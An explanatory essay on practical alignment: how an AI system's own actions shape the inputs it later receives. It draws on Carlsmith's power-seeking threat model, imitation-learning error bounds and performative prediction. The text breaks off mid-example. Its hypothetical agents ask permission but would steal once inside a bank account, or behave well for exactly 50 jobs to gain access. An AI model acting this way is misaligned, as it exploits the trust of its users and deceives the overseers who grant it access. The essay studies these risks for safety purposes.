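# Alignment on the inputs an AI system encounters, when its own behaviour decides which inputs those are

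## What does it mean for an AI to be aligned on the inputs it encounters?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build or use them intend. A demanding definition requires an aligned system to behave well in every situation that could arise, while a more modest one requires this only in the situations the system will actually meet. The modest definition is attractive because nobody can test a system on everything, and because misbehaviour that never happens does no harm. But the situations a system meets depend partly on what it does. If an assistant asks its user a question, its next input is the answer, whereas if it starts work without asking, its next input is the result of its first step. Two systems with the same job can therefore have to behave well on different inputs to count as aligned under the modest definition.

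An input is a piece of information a system receives, such as a user's message, a file's contents or an error report from a program it has run. The system's policy is the rule by which it turns each input, and any history it retains, into an output or an action. A policy also covers inputs the system never receives, just as a thermostat that cuts the heating at 25 degrees has that rule even in a house that never gets so warm. The environment is everything outside the policy that determines what the system receives next, including users, tools and the people who decide where to deploy it.

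A policy's encountered inputs are the inputs it receives when it runs in an environment. They can vary from run to run, because users differ and many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random. The policy's induced distribution gives the probability that it encounters each input. The distribution is called "induced" because the policy helps produce it, and changing either the policy or the environment can change it.

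### Full and practical alignment

The names of both definitions come from Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He defines misaligned behaviour as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that arises from problems with the system's objectives. If a trading system tries to make money, as its designers wished, but loses it by misjudging a share price, the failure is one of competence and the behaviour is not misaligned. Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company, rather than giving a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous way to separate failures of objectives from other failures, and suggests that one could, if necessary, drop the word "alignment" and speak only of unintended or catastrophic behaviour. The lack of a rigorous distinction matters little here, because the question of inputs arises in the same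 form whatever class of bad behaviour one wants to rule out.

A system is *fully aligned*, in Carlsmith's terms, if it shows no misaligned behaviour in response to any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe. This includes extremely unlikely events, such as a nuclear bomb, an asteroid and a bolt of lightning striking the same bridge in the same millisecond, but not a change in the laws of physics. Three provisos make this standard easier to meet. Inputs have to arrive through the channels the designers intended, so rewriting the numbers inside a neural network does not count as giving it an input. Honest mistakes, even catastrophic ones, do not count against the system. The system also does not have to share its designers' values completely. For example, a household robot that meets something bizarre can shut itself down or ask a human, and remain fully aligned.

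Carlsmith calls a system *practically aligned* if it shows no misaligned behaviour "on any of the inputs it will *in fact* receive". In a footnote, he adds that practical alignment is relative to a set of inputs. He thinks full alignment is so desirable for safety because it guarantees practical alignment without anyone having to predict or control what the system receives. He also considers it a red flag about a project if its system would harm people or seize power in some physically possible circumstances. Even so, he ends the discussion by saying that "it's practical alignment that we care about".

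Both definitions have narrower versions for power-seeking, which Carlsmith abbreviates to PS. A fully PS-aligned system never engages in misaligned power-seeking on any physically possible input, and a practically PS-aligned system never does so on the inputs it will actually receive. A system can meet either narrower definition and still be misaligned in other ways. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms when it should also supply town B. This behaviour is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but the system is not trying to gain or keep power over anyone. Carlsmith still expects sufficiently capable planners with bad objectives to usually seek power too, because power helps with almost any objective.

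Joe Carlsmith gives a six-premise argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity by seeking power. His third premise is that it will be much harder to build advanced systems that would avoid such power-seeking on every input they would meet in use than to build systems that wouldn't avoid it but still look attractive to deploy. His fourth is that some deployed systems will then meet inputs on which they do seek power, and will collectively cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage.

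### Good behaviour on a set, and inputs that stay within it

Carlsmith divides the task of practical alignment, for power-seeking, into two parts. Designers must build a system whose objectives don't lead to misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs X. They and other decision-makers must then restrict the inputs the system receives to X. The larger X is, the less practical alignment depends on this restriction, and with full PS-alignment the restriction is unnecessary.

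Carlsmith considers some methods that act on the system itself, such as trying to shape its objectives or keeping its abilities narrow, and others that act on its circumstances. A system on a computer without an internet connection can't do certain kinds of hacking, and a system that expects to be caught lying and punished for it may have no reason to lie. This makes practical alignment easier to achieve than full alignment, but also more fragile. Carlsmith calls practical PS-alignment "a much more flexible and contingent property" because it depends on how a system's capabilities, objectives and circumstances interact. For example, an engineer can bring it about by disconnecting the system from the internet, without changing its policy, and someone else can undo it by reconnecting the system.

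Carlsmith notes that a system can affect its own circumstances. Ideally, he writes, the inputs in deployment would come from the same distribution as the inputs in training, where people have watched the system behave well. He doubts that anyone can match the two closely for systems that understand their strategic situation. One reason is that the world changes, and he adds in parentheses that the system's own actions can change it. Another is that the system may have more real influence in deployment than it had in training, and a sophisticated system might recognise the difference.

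He makes the point about actions in passing while discussing training, but it applies equally to the two-part task. If a system's actions help determine what it receives next, designers cannot first fix the policy and then treat the restriction to X as a separate job for the security team, because the policy itself affects whether inputs stay inside X. Full alignment avoids this complication because the set of physically possible inputs is the same for every policy. The suspicion of circularity arises because the set of encountered inputs depends on the policy.

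### The definition in Carlsmith's later essays

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith keeps the standard but no longer builds his account on full and practical alignment. He counts the problem as solved when people have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on their main beneficial abilities, and have avoided losing control to them. This requires that some AI systems would choose to help us make the next generation safe, given the options they actually face, but not what he calls complete alignment, in which AI systems share all the values we would endorse after ideal reflection.

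A reader of the 2024 notes from which that essay grew, also titled *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, asked about a society in which AI systems with alien goals lawfully come to hold most of the wealth and political power. Carlsmith still used the older vocabulary in his reply. He said he would call those systems practically PS-misaligned if such a future turned out to be nearly worthless, though he saw a case for reserving the term for uncooperative power-seeking. Extending the term to these systems would change which behaviour counts as a failure, but not which inputs count.

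Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (August 2025) broadens what counts as an input. The essay is about "dangerous inputs", meaning situations in which an AI system could successfully act against its designers' wishes to gain power. Carlsmith repeats that a system need not behave safely on every possible dangerous input, only on those it will in fact be exposed to. His 2021 example of an input was a text prompt, but a footnote in the 2025 essay extends the term to the system's whole situation: its environment, the actions open to it and its history. Under this wider definition, two systems that receive the same message have different inputs if only one of them holds the password to a bank account. Because the definition includes history, a system's earlier actions are also part of the input it is now responding to. The essay also argues that restricting inputs has limits, because the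 more useful and consequential the work people want from a system, the less they can rely on keeping it away from dangerous inputs.

By November 2025 the wording was again close to that of 2021. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith argues that strange, inhuman motivations can be good enough if they produce safe behaviour in practice on any dangerous inputs the system is actually exposed to. He also argues that corrigibility, roughly the disposition of an AI system with imperfect motives to follow instructions and accept correction anyway, is relative to a particular environment and level of capability, and that a system does not need it across all possible inputs.

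### Two policies, P and Q

A small example shows how the definitions differ. A user gives an agent a bookkeeping job that requires figures from the company's bank account, and leaves it the login details. At this first input, the agent can either ask the user to look up the figures or log in itself. The user is happy with either. If the agent asks, the user takes over and the job ends. If it logs in, it receives a second input, in which it is inside the account and able to move money. These are the only two inputs in the example.

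Policy P asks for permission before entering the account, but if it were ever inside, it would transfer money to buy computing power for its own purposes. Policy Q enters without asking, reads the figures and logs out.

| Policy | At the first input | At the second input | Encountered inputs | Practically aligned? | Fully aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | asks the user | would misuse the access | the first only | yes | no |
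| Q | goes ahead | uses the access with care | both | yes | yes |

P is practically aligned because the only input it encounters is one it handles well. It is not fully aligned, because its rule for the second input is bad, and that rule is as much a part of P as its habit of asking. In terms of Carlsmith's two-part task, the set X on which P behaves well contains only the first input, and P keeps itself inside X without help from a security team.

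P is practically aligned only in this environment. Suppose the company changes its software so that every bookkeeping job begins with the agent already logged in. P now encounters the second input and steals, so it is no longer practically aligned, even though P itself has not changed. Q remains practically aligned after the change.

### What "encountered" can mean

So far we have assumed that P always asks, which makes it obvious which inputs it encounters. Real systems are less consistent. Suppose P asks in 999 jobs out of 1,000, at random, and goes ahead without asking in the other. Whether this version of P is practically aligned depends on how we interpret "the inputs it will in fact receive".

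Taken literally, the phrase refers only to the inputs the system actually receives. The summary of Carlsmith's report in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, uses this reading. It says that a system that seeks power on some inputs is practically misaligned if it actually receives them. On this reading the unsteady P is practically aligned if it happens never to log in. Over 100 jobs the chance of that is 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 90 per cent. Over 1,000 jobs it is about 37 per cent, and over 10,000 it is less than one in 20,000. Two companies could run the same policy in the same kind of environment and get opposite verdicts by luck, and neither could know its verdict until the last job was done. This makes the reading more useful for judging a deployment afterwards than for deciding whether to deploy. Carlsmith's third premise already requires more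 than this reading, because it is about inputs that systems *would* encounter if deployed and so has to cover systems that nobody has deployed yet.

One can instead define the encountered inputs as all the inputs that could arise when this policy runs in this environment. That fits Carlsmith's footnote and his talk of a set X. The unsteady P now fails outright, however few jobs it does, because the second input could arise and P would misuse it. Whether P passes no longer depends on luck, but it is hard to limit what "could" covers. A language model that samples its words at random typically gives some tiny probability to an immense range of outputs, so an immense range of inputs could follow, and a standard meant to be modest moves back towards full alignment.

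The remaining possibility is to ask how probable the bad inputs are under the induced distribution itself. For the unsteady P, the probability of reaching the second input and misusing it is one in 1,000 per job. People can estimate this probability from trials before deployment and compare it with a limit they have chosen. But this standard allows failures as long as they are rare, whereas a single failure is enough to violate the standard of "no failure on any input". Over 10,000 jobs, the unsteady P would be expected to steal about ten times.

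Carlsmith uses both standards. When he argues that alien motives might be good enough, he compares AI systems to image classifiers, which are useful because they get enough cases right, without matching human judgement on every picture. For dangerous inputs, though, he requires safe behaviour on *any* that the system meets. The stricter standard makes sense there because, while a classifier's errors simply add up, an agent that has misused its access once may have copied itself elsewhere or locked its owners out, so that the cases after the first failure no longer resemble those before it. Carlsmith likens such systems to an engineered virus that could kill most of humanity, and says a laboratory storing one should be able to withstand even a nuclear attack, because such attacks are too likely to ignore. That is still a judgement about probability, but the tolerable failure rate is too low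 for ordinary testing to confirm, since even 10,000 trials without a failure would leave a rate of one in 10,000 plausible.

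## How does a policy change the inputs it later receives?

In the bookkeeping example, a single choice decided whether the agent ever saw inside the bank account. Real systems make many such choices, which affect later inputs in four ways. A system's outputs stay in the text it later reads, and its actions change the files, tools and surroundings it will observe. People respond to what it does. Finally, the people who deploy it give it more or less access depending on its record.

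### Outputs that come back as inputs

A language model writes its reply a fragment at a time, and before each fragment it processes its whole context, which is the conversation or work log so far, including its own earlier replies. In an ordinary chat, the user's messages keep adding input the model didn't write. Researchers can remove the user by connecting two copies of one model, so that after the opening instruction each copy receives only output from the same policy.

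The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published with the model in May 2025, describes 200 conversations between two copies of the model, each 30 turns long. The opening instructions were minimal, such as telling the model that it had complete freedom. Almost all the conversations soon turned to consciousness, and by turn 30 most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit and strings of emoji. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the drift to small biases that build up when output is fed back as input. If each copy returns a slightly stronger version of what it received, the conversation can change a great deal in 30 turns.

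When Anthropic let the copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual stage. The model and its partner were the same as before, but with one more action available, the policy no longer received the inputs of turn 20.

Later models' conversations end differently. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the test with 200 conversations per model. The spiritual ending appeared in 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none from the 4.5 generation onwards. Opus 4.6 most often ended by exchanging single emoji, and 55 per cent of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to finish. However, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other developers' models still reach the spiritual state and stay there. The results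 may differ partly because that study also counts "symbolic compression" as spiritual bliss, while Anthropic puts plain emoji exchanges in a separate category.

The two accounts agree that a model left with its own output settles into a characteristic pattern. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) found the same in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The study converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style. For every model, when copies of it debated each other, their final replies were closer to one another than to those of any other model.

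### Actions that change what the system observes

An agent that writes a wrong figure into a database will find the wrong figure there when it looks again. The mistake is now in both the agent's context and the database, and correcting one does not correct the other.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the effect of an agent's history from the effect of errors left in its environment. Their agents filled in grids, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up values and entering them. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the grid held a wrong value after the agent had received a message confirming that this value was successfully set. The researchers also took 319 runs in which an agent had already made a wrong entry and froze each one two-thirds of the way through the task. They edited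 the history, left the grid unchanged, and had a different model continue. They then measured what share of the next few unfinished squares, usually including the wrong one, ended up correct.

With the history unchanged, the score was 50 per cent. Rewriting the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the right value lowered the score to 44 per cent, even though the right value was now visible. A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the right value raised the score to 66 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for a note of the same length with no useful content. In a second set of tasks, a message reported that a database change had either succeeded or failed. When the change had not happened, task success was 28 per cent with the success message and 45 per cent with the failure message. When the change had happened, task success was 49 per cent with the success message and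 38 per cent with the failure message.

The note differs from the rewritten history in more than truthfulness. It also comes from the user and makes clear that work remains, so the experiment doesn't isolate why the note helps and the rewritten history hurts. It does show that tidying an agent's log doesn't give it the same inputs as an agent that never made the mistake.

### People and other systems that respond

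*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. It gives the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If the system works well, drivers brake and avoid the predicted collisions, which makes the predictions false and changes the data the system later receives. If a crash predictor trained on summer data is later used in snow, its inputs also shift, but the shift isn't auto-induced because the predictor's behaviour didn't cause it.

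The collision warning causes a shift that everyone wants. A news service that recommends inflammatory articles may cause a less welcome one. Moderate readers may leave, which changes who uses the service. Those who stay may become more interested in such articles, which changes what a given reader clicks on. Either change can make the readers easier to predict, so the service's measured accuracy may rise even though it has become no better at predicting its original readers.

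The respondents can also be other AI systems. When Ko and Geiping paired different models in debate, Claude Haiku drew its partners towards its own style, including its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A policy that strongly influences its partners therefore receives inputs that resemble its own output, even when it is talking to a different model.

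### Access that follows the record

A model's behaviour can lead its deployer to widen or withdraw its access, which changes the inputs it later receives. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that kept working where earlier models had stopped, and so encountered situations they had not. During limited internal use, it behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, which temporarily cut off the model's inputs. It then wrote new evaluations based on the behaviour it had seen, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access.

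In August 2026, Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, more access by making auto mode the default on several subscription plans. In auto mode, users no longer approve each action themselves. Anthropic justifies the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* with tests in which auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. An earlier Anthropic study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users were increasingly letting Claude Code run without approving its actions. Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but adds that some users may just have been adjusting the settings to their taste.

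A system can also gain wider access without a good record. Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, which could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless or that people had stopped reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the second possibility approval fatigue.

Of the four routes, changes in access matter most for the definition of practical alignment. A mistake in the context or an annoyed customer usually changes which inputs a system receives but not its access. A deployer who changes the system's access also changes how much harm it can do when an input arrives. Good conduct can therefore lead to a system's first high-stakes input, because the deployer may respond by granting more access.

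Suppose the bookkeeping company gives an agent standing access to the bank account after 50 jobs without an error, and permanently rules out any agent that makes an error sooner. Policy P always asks before entering the account, but would steal if it were already inside. It completes 50 jobs without an error, starts the next one inside the account, and steals. Policy R would also steal from inside the account, but it makes a harmless arithmetic slip in one job out of 20. Its chance of completing 50 jobs without a slip is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. Because R is worse at arithmetic, it is much less likely than P to receive the input on which both would steal, and so much more likely to end up practically aligned.

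P's 50 good jobs don't show how it behaves inside the account, because P did them before it had access. An evaluator who watches only those jobs would pass P, and so would one who treats the company's access rules as fixed. If the environment includes the people who grant access, as it does here, the input that follows the promotion is one of P's encountered inputs, and P fails. P can fail this way without planning ahead, though a system that understood the company's rule and aimed to get the money would have a reason to behave well for exactly 50 jobs.

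### How errors compound

Researchers have calculated how much harm self-caused inputs can do in imitation learning, where a learner trains on recordings of a teacher, such as a person steering a car in a racing game, and learns to do what the teacher did in each situation. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the usual statistical guarantees assume that test inputs come from the same source as training inputs. That assumption fails here because the learner's steering decides what it sees next. If the teacher never leaves the middle of the road, the recordings contain no examples of how to get back from the verge.

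Let the task have T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, where a fully bad step costs 1. In the situations the teacher meets, the learner departs from the teacher's action with an average probability of ε per step. The worst case then follows from a short argument:

1. Until its first departure, the learner has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in the teacher's situations. The probability that the first departure comes at a given step is therefore no more than the learner's error rate at that step.
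2. After that departure, the learner may be in situations that no recording covers. Training puts no limit on its errors there, so in the worst case every remaining step is bad. That adds at most T to the cost.
3. The error rates at the T steps add up to εT. Multiplying by the worst-case cost of T gives at most εT × T = εT².

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states this as J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + εT², where J is the expected total cost of a run. It calls the bound tight because in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of T.

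With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100 bad steps, or every step in the run. A learner that matches its teacher 99 per cent of the time thus comes with no guarantee at all. The actual number depends on what a wrong action does to later inputs:

| Effect of a wrong action, if the learner errs 1 per cent of the time | Expected bad steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No effect on later steps | 1 |
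| Later steps are wrong until a second error happens to put them right | about 29 |
| All later steps are wrong | about 37 |
| Upper bound, εT² | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from the formula T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2, which Ross and colleagues quote from earlier work on predicting sequences. When εT is small, doubling the length of the run roughly quadruples the number of bad steps in the second and third rows.

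The proposed remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains the learner on inputs that its own actions bring about. The learner first trains on the teacher's runs. It then does the task itself, and the teacher gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The designers add these answers to the data, train a new policy on all the data so far, and repeat. They finally keep whichever policy did best in a separate check.

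If the resulting policy has an error rate of ε on its own inputs, its extra cost over a run of T steps is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the learner does the first part of a run and the teacher does the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two would act differently at that step, and then it adds at most u. It takes T such moves to get from a run done entirely by the teacher to one done entirely by the learner, and the disagreement probabilities again add up to εT. For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 1 bad step if u is 1 and 5 bad steps if u is 5.

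The improvement depends on several conditions. The teacher must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to εT². The teacher must also be available to label situations that the learner's actions led to, and some policy of the kind being trained must do well on all the collected data together. The two bounds also define ε differently. The original ε is *off-policy*, meaning that it is measured on inputs that another policy brought about, while DAgger's ε is *on-policy*, measured on inputs that the tested policy itself brought about. A learner with 1 per cent error off-policy is not guaranteed to be able to reach 1 per cent on-policy. The proof of DAgger's guarantee also relies on technical assumptions about the loss function and requires a number of training rounds that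 grows at least roughly in proportion to T.

Collecting on-policy data also means letting a partly trained learner make mistakes. That is harmless in a racing game, but not when an agent might be impossible to correct after its first serious mistake.

### Do language models' errors compound?

The εT² bound describes a worst case, and language models could in principle be unaffected by their own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but for Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they ran this way, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within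 15 turns.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To test whether the length of the context or the errors in it caused this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed nearly perfect, so length alone hardly affected their accuracy. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest it may happen because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and after a series of mistakes the most likely continuation may be another mistake.

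*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents built on small language models, which tend to repeat a command they have just seen fail. Having the failed command's text in the context accounts for 83 per cent of the effect. Replacing that text with a description of what went wrong removes most of the effect.

Self-conditioning does not always occur. Qwen3 thinking models, which reason at length before answering, kept a stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. The inputs were as bad as before, but the policy responded to them differently. The type of task matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which also uses Qwen3 models, reports that the models could still track a counter that rose by one each turn under conditions where they failed to track the running total.

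The running total is an artificial task, so Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks. They estimate that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because they had to judge by eye which steps were wrong and what had caused them.

Agents correct many of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs by agents using websites and office software, and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of these (52 per cent) without outside help, often within a few steps. The rate was 55 per cent in one collection of tasks and 33 per cent in another, which used a different model. These figures bear on the condition that mistakes must be recoverable, but not quite directly, because u depends on whether the *teacher*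 could recover, and the study measured whether the agent did. The remaining errors lasted until the end of the recorded run, and for those, growth with the square of T is a real possibility.

### Shifting inputs by accident and by training

In the examples so far, a policy's effect on its inputs could be a by-product. A learner that drifts onto the verge gains nothing from being there. But training can also favour policies *because* of the inputs they bring about, if those inputs are easier to handle or earn a higher score. Krueger and colleagues studied how this can happen even when designers have tried to prevent it.

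In one experiment, an agent plays a repeated game against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. The designers reward it only for the current round, so it should learn never to cooperate, and with an ordinary learning algorithm it almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often cooperated. The reward was the same, but learners that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the extra points, so the selection step kept them.

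Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, even without a selection step. In those runs it cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that repeats its moves is often cooperating again when the reward for its previous cooperation arrives, so the algorithm can credit the current move instead of the previous one.

The researchers also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected both who used the service and what they liked. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and made it change its readers faster. The method caused no extra change in readers when recommenders were less than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the chance to influence readers. As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could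 benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

These experiments used tiny learners in environments designed to include the incentive, so they show that the mechanism exists but not how common it is. Researchers have since developed a theory, called performative prediction, of the general problem of models that change the data they are judged on. Developers also now train language models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions and so normally encourages it to influence its future inputs. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may be why thinking models are not thrown off by their earlier mistakes, since it orients a model towards succeeding at the task rather than continuing the text. If so, reinforcement learning makes a policy better at handling the inputs it causes and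 also rewards it for causing inputs that lead to success.

Practical alignment doesn't depend on why a policy meets the inputs it does, but the reason helps predict what happens when the environment changes. A policy that stays out of the bank account only out of habit may continue to do so when the software changes, whereas one that stays out because training rewarded it for avoiding scrutiny may go in once nobody is checking. OpenAI attributes its long-running model's new failures to the same persistence that makes the model useful, but this explanation doesn't settle whether training had rewarded the model for getting past that kind of obstacle or the behaviour was a side effect of learning to keep going.

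## Is alignment on encountered inputs a fixed point?

A fixed point of an operation is anything the operation leaves unchanged, such as 1 under squaring. Practical alignment seems like it might involve one, because the inputs that decide whether a policy passes depend on what that policy does. This dependence is harmless for a finished policy in a known environment, because one can work out which inputs the policy meets and then check how it behaves on them. The difficulty arises earlier, while designers are still choosing training inputs, because training changes the policy, which in turn changes the inputs it meets.

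### The inputs a finished policy can reach

We can define an operation that takes a set of inputs and returns every input a job can start with, plus every input that could come next after the policy responds to a member of the set. Applying it to the empty set gives just the starting inputs, and each further round adds the inputs that can follow the latest additions. The policy's *reachable set* is everything these rounds produce. For this to work, an "input" has to include whatever determines what can come next, such as the agent's history and whether it is logged in. Carlsmith's wider sense of the word from 2025 includes all of this.

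The reachable set is a fixed point because applying the operation to it leaves it unchanged. It is also the *least* fixed point, meaning that every other one contains it, because any fixed point must include the starting inputs, therefore whatever can follow them, and so on. If "encountered" means "could arise", practical alignment requires the policy to behave well on the whole reachable set. We can construct that set without referring to good behaviour, so the definition is not circular. Similarly, a person's ancestors are their parents and the parents of their ancestors. The word "ancestors" appears in its own definition, but anyone can list a person's ancestors by starting with the parents and working back.

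Policy P from the bookkeeping example shows why the word "least" matters. Suppose an agent that gets into the bank account stays in, so that the second input (being inside the account) leads to itself again. P asks the user at the first input, and the job ends there.

| Set of inputs | What the operation returns under P | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|
| none | the first | no |
| the first | the first | yes, the least |
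| the second | both | no |
| both | both | yes |

In the last row, the first input is present because jobs start with it, but the second is present only because it follows from itself. P behaves well on the first input and steals on the second. If the definition required only a fixed point, P would pass on the set containing the first input alone and fail on the set containing both. But P never enters the account in a job that starts with the first input, so it encounters only the smaller set. Under policy Q, which logs in, the first input leads to the second, so the set containing both is the only fixed point.

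The induced distribution is no more circular than the reachable set. The environment determines the probabilities of the starting inputs, the policy's responses to those inputs then determine the probabilities of the next ones, and so on until the job ends.

### Proving that inputs stay within a set

Nobody can list every input a language-model agent might reach. Engineers who verify software have the same problem with the states of a program, and they often solve it with an *inductive invariant*, a property that holds at the start and is preserved by every possible step. It therefore holds in every state the program can reach. For an agent, the inputs with such a property include every input it can reach and may include others. If the policy behaves well on all of them, it is practically aligned, and we don't need to work out which ones actually occur.

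"The agent is not logged in" is such a property for P. Jobs start with the agent logged out, P responds by asking, and the agent stays logged out when the user takes over the job. P also behaves well whenever the agent is logged out, which completes the proof.

For the proof to work, a property must be true of P's inputs and remain true after each step P takes. "No money is missing" is true of every input P encounters, but it is also true of a state P never encounters, in which the agent has just logged in to the account, and from there P steals. Adding "and the agent is not logged in" to the property excludes that state, and the proof then succeeds. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of bad behaviour, because the engineer may have chosen a property that covers too many inputs.

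For a finished policy, Carlsmith's two-part task amounts to finding an inductive invariant, a set X of inputs such that the policy behaves well on X and the inputs stay inside X. Writing out the proof also shows which facts about the environment it relies on. For P, one such fact is that jobs start with the agent logged out.

### Choosing X before the policy exists

Designers choose a set X of inputs to train and test on. Training on X produces a policy, and the policy determines the reachable set. The designers want the reachable set to lie inside X, but they can check this only after they have chosen X and trained the policy.

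This makes Carlsmith's two tasks interact. Suppose the designers expect their bookkeeping agent to ask the user for the figures, so they train it only on the first input and reward it for finishing quickly. Logging in is quicker than asking, so the trained agent logs in and reaches the second input, on which nobody has trained it. The designers have done the first task well, since the user is happy for the agent to log in, but that success has undone the second. The influence also runs the other way. If the security team withholds the login details, the second input becomes unreachable and training on it seems wasteful, which leaves the agent unprepared if someone later restores the access.

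Full alignment, where X contains every physically possible input, is a trivial solution in the mathematical sense. It automatically meets the condition on X, but makes the first task as hard as possible.

A less extreme approach is to let X grow. The designers train on X, run the policy until it has met every input it can reach, add any new inputs to X and train again, never discarding anything. If there are finitely many possible inputs and training always succeeds on the current X, some round must eventually find nothing new. The process then ends, with the reachable set inside X. DAgger, the imitation-learning algorithm, accumulates data in this way. For a real agent, though, there are so many possible inputs that the process might take too long to be useful, and, as with DAgger, a partly trained policy may make mistakes in each round.

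### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out a mathematical theory of this loop for predictive models in *Performative Prediction*. In their first example, a bank predicts a high risk of default for a loan applicant and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. The bank's prediction helps to fulfil itself, unlike the crash warning in Krueger and colleagues' example, which defeats itself.

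Economists had debated such predictions long before. A survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), traces the debate to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would change the economy and so invalidate themselves. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that some forecast will still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps. If the forecast and outcome both lie between 0 and 1, the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

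Perdomo and colleagues replace the single forecast with a model that makes many predictions, and write θ for its adjustable parameters. Their *distribution map* D assigns to each θ the distribution of data D(θ) that results from deploying that model. This is the induced distribution under another name. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on a piece of data z. The *performative risk* is a model's average loss on the data its own deployment produces:

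PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ appears twice, because the model both makes the predictions and changes the data. That leads to two different standards for a good model:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on the data its own deployment produces. Anyone who retrains on those data gets the same model back, so it is a fixed point of retraining.
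- A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, with every model judged on its own data.

One can check whether a model is stable by deploying only that model, collecting data and looking for another that fits the data better. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that optimality is much harder to check, because one has to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would itself produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model generates never contradict it, even when a better model exists.

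### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark x, either +1 or −1. The model forecasts a probability of heads of ½ + θx, and the coin then lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx. μ is the bias the coin has regardless of the forecast, and ε is the strength of the feedback from forecast to outcome (in the imitation-learning bounds, it is an error rate). The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with heads counting as 1 and tails as 0.

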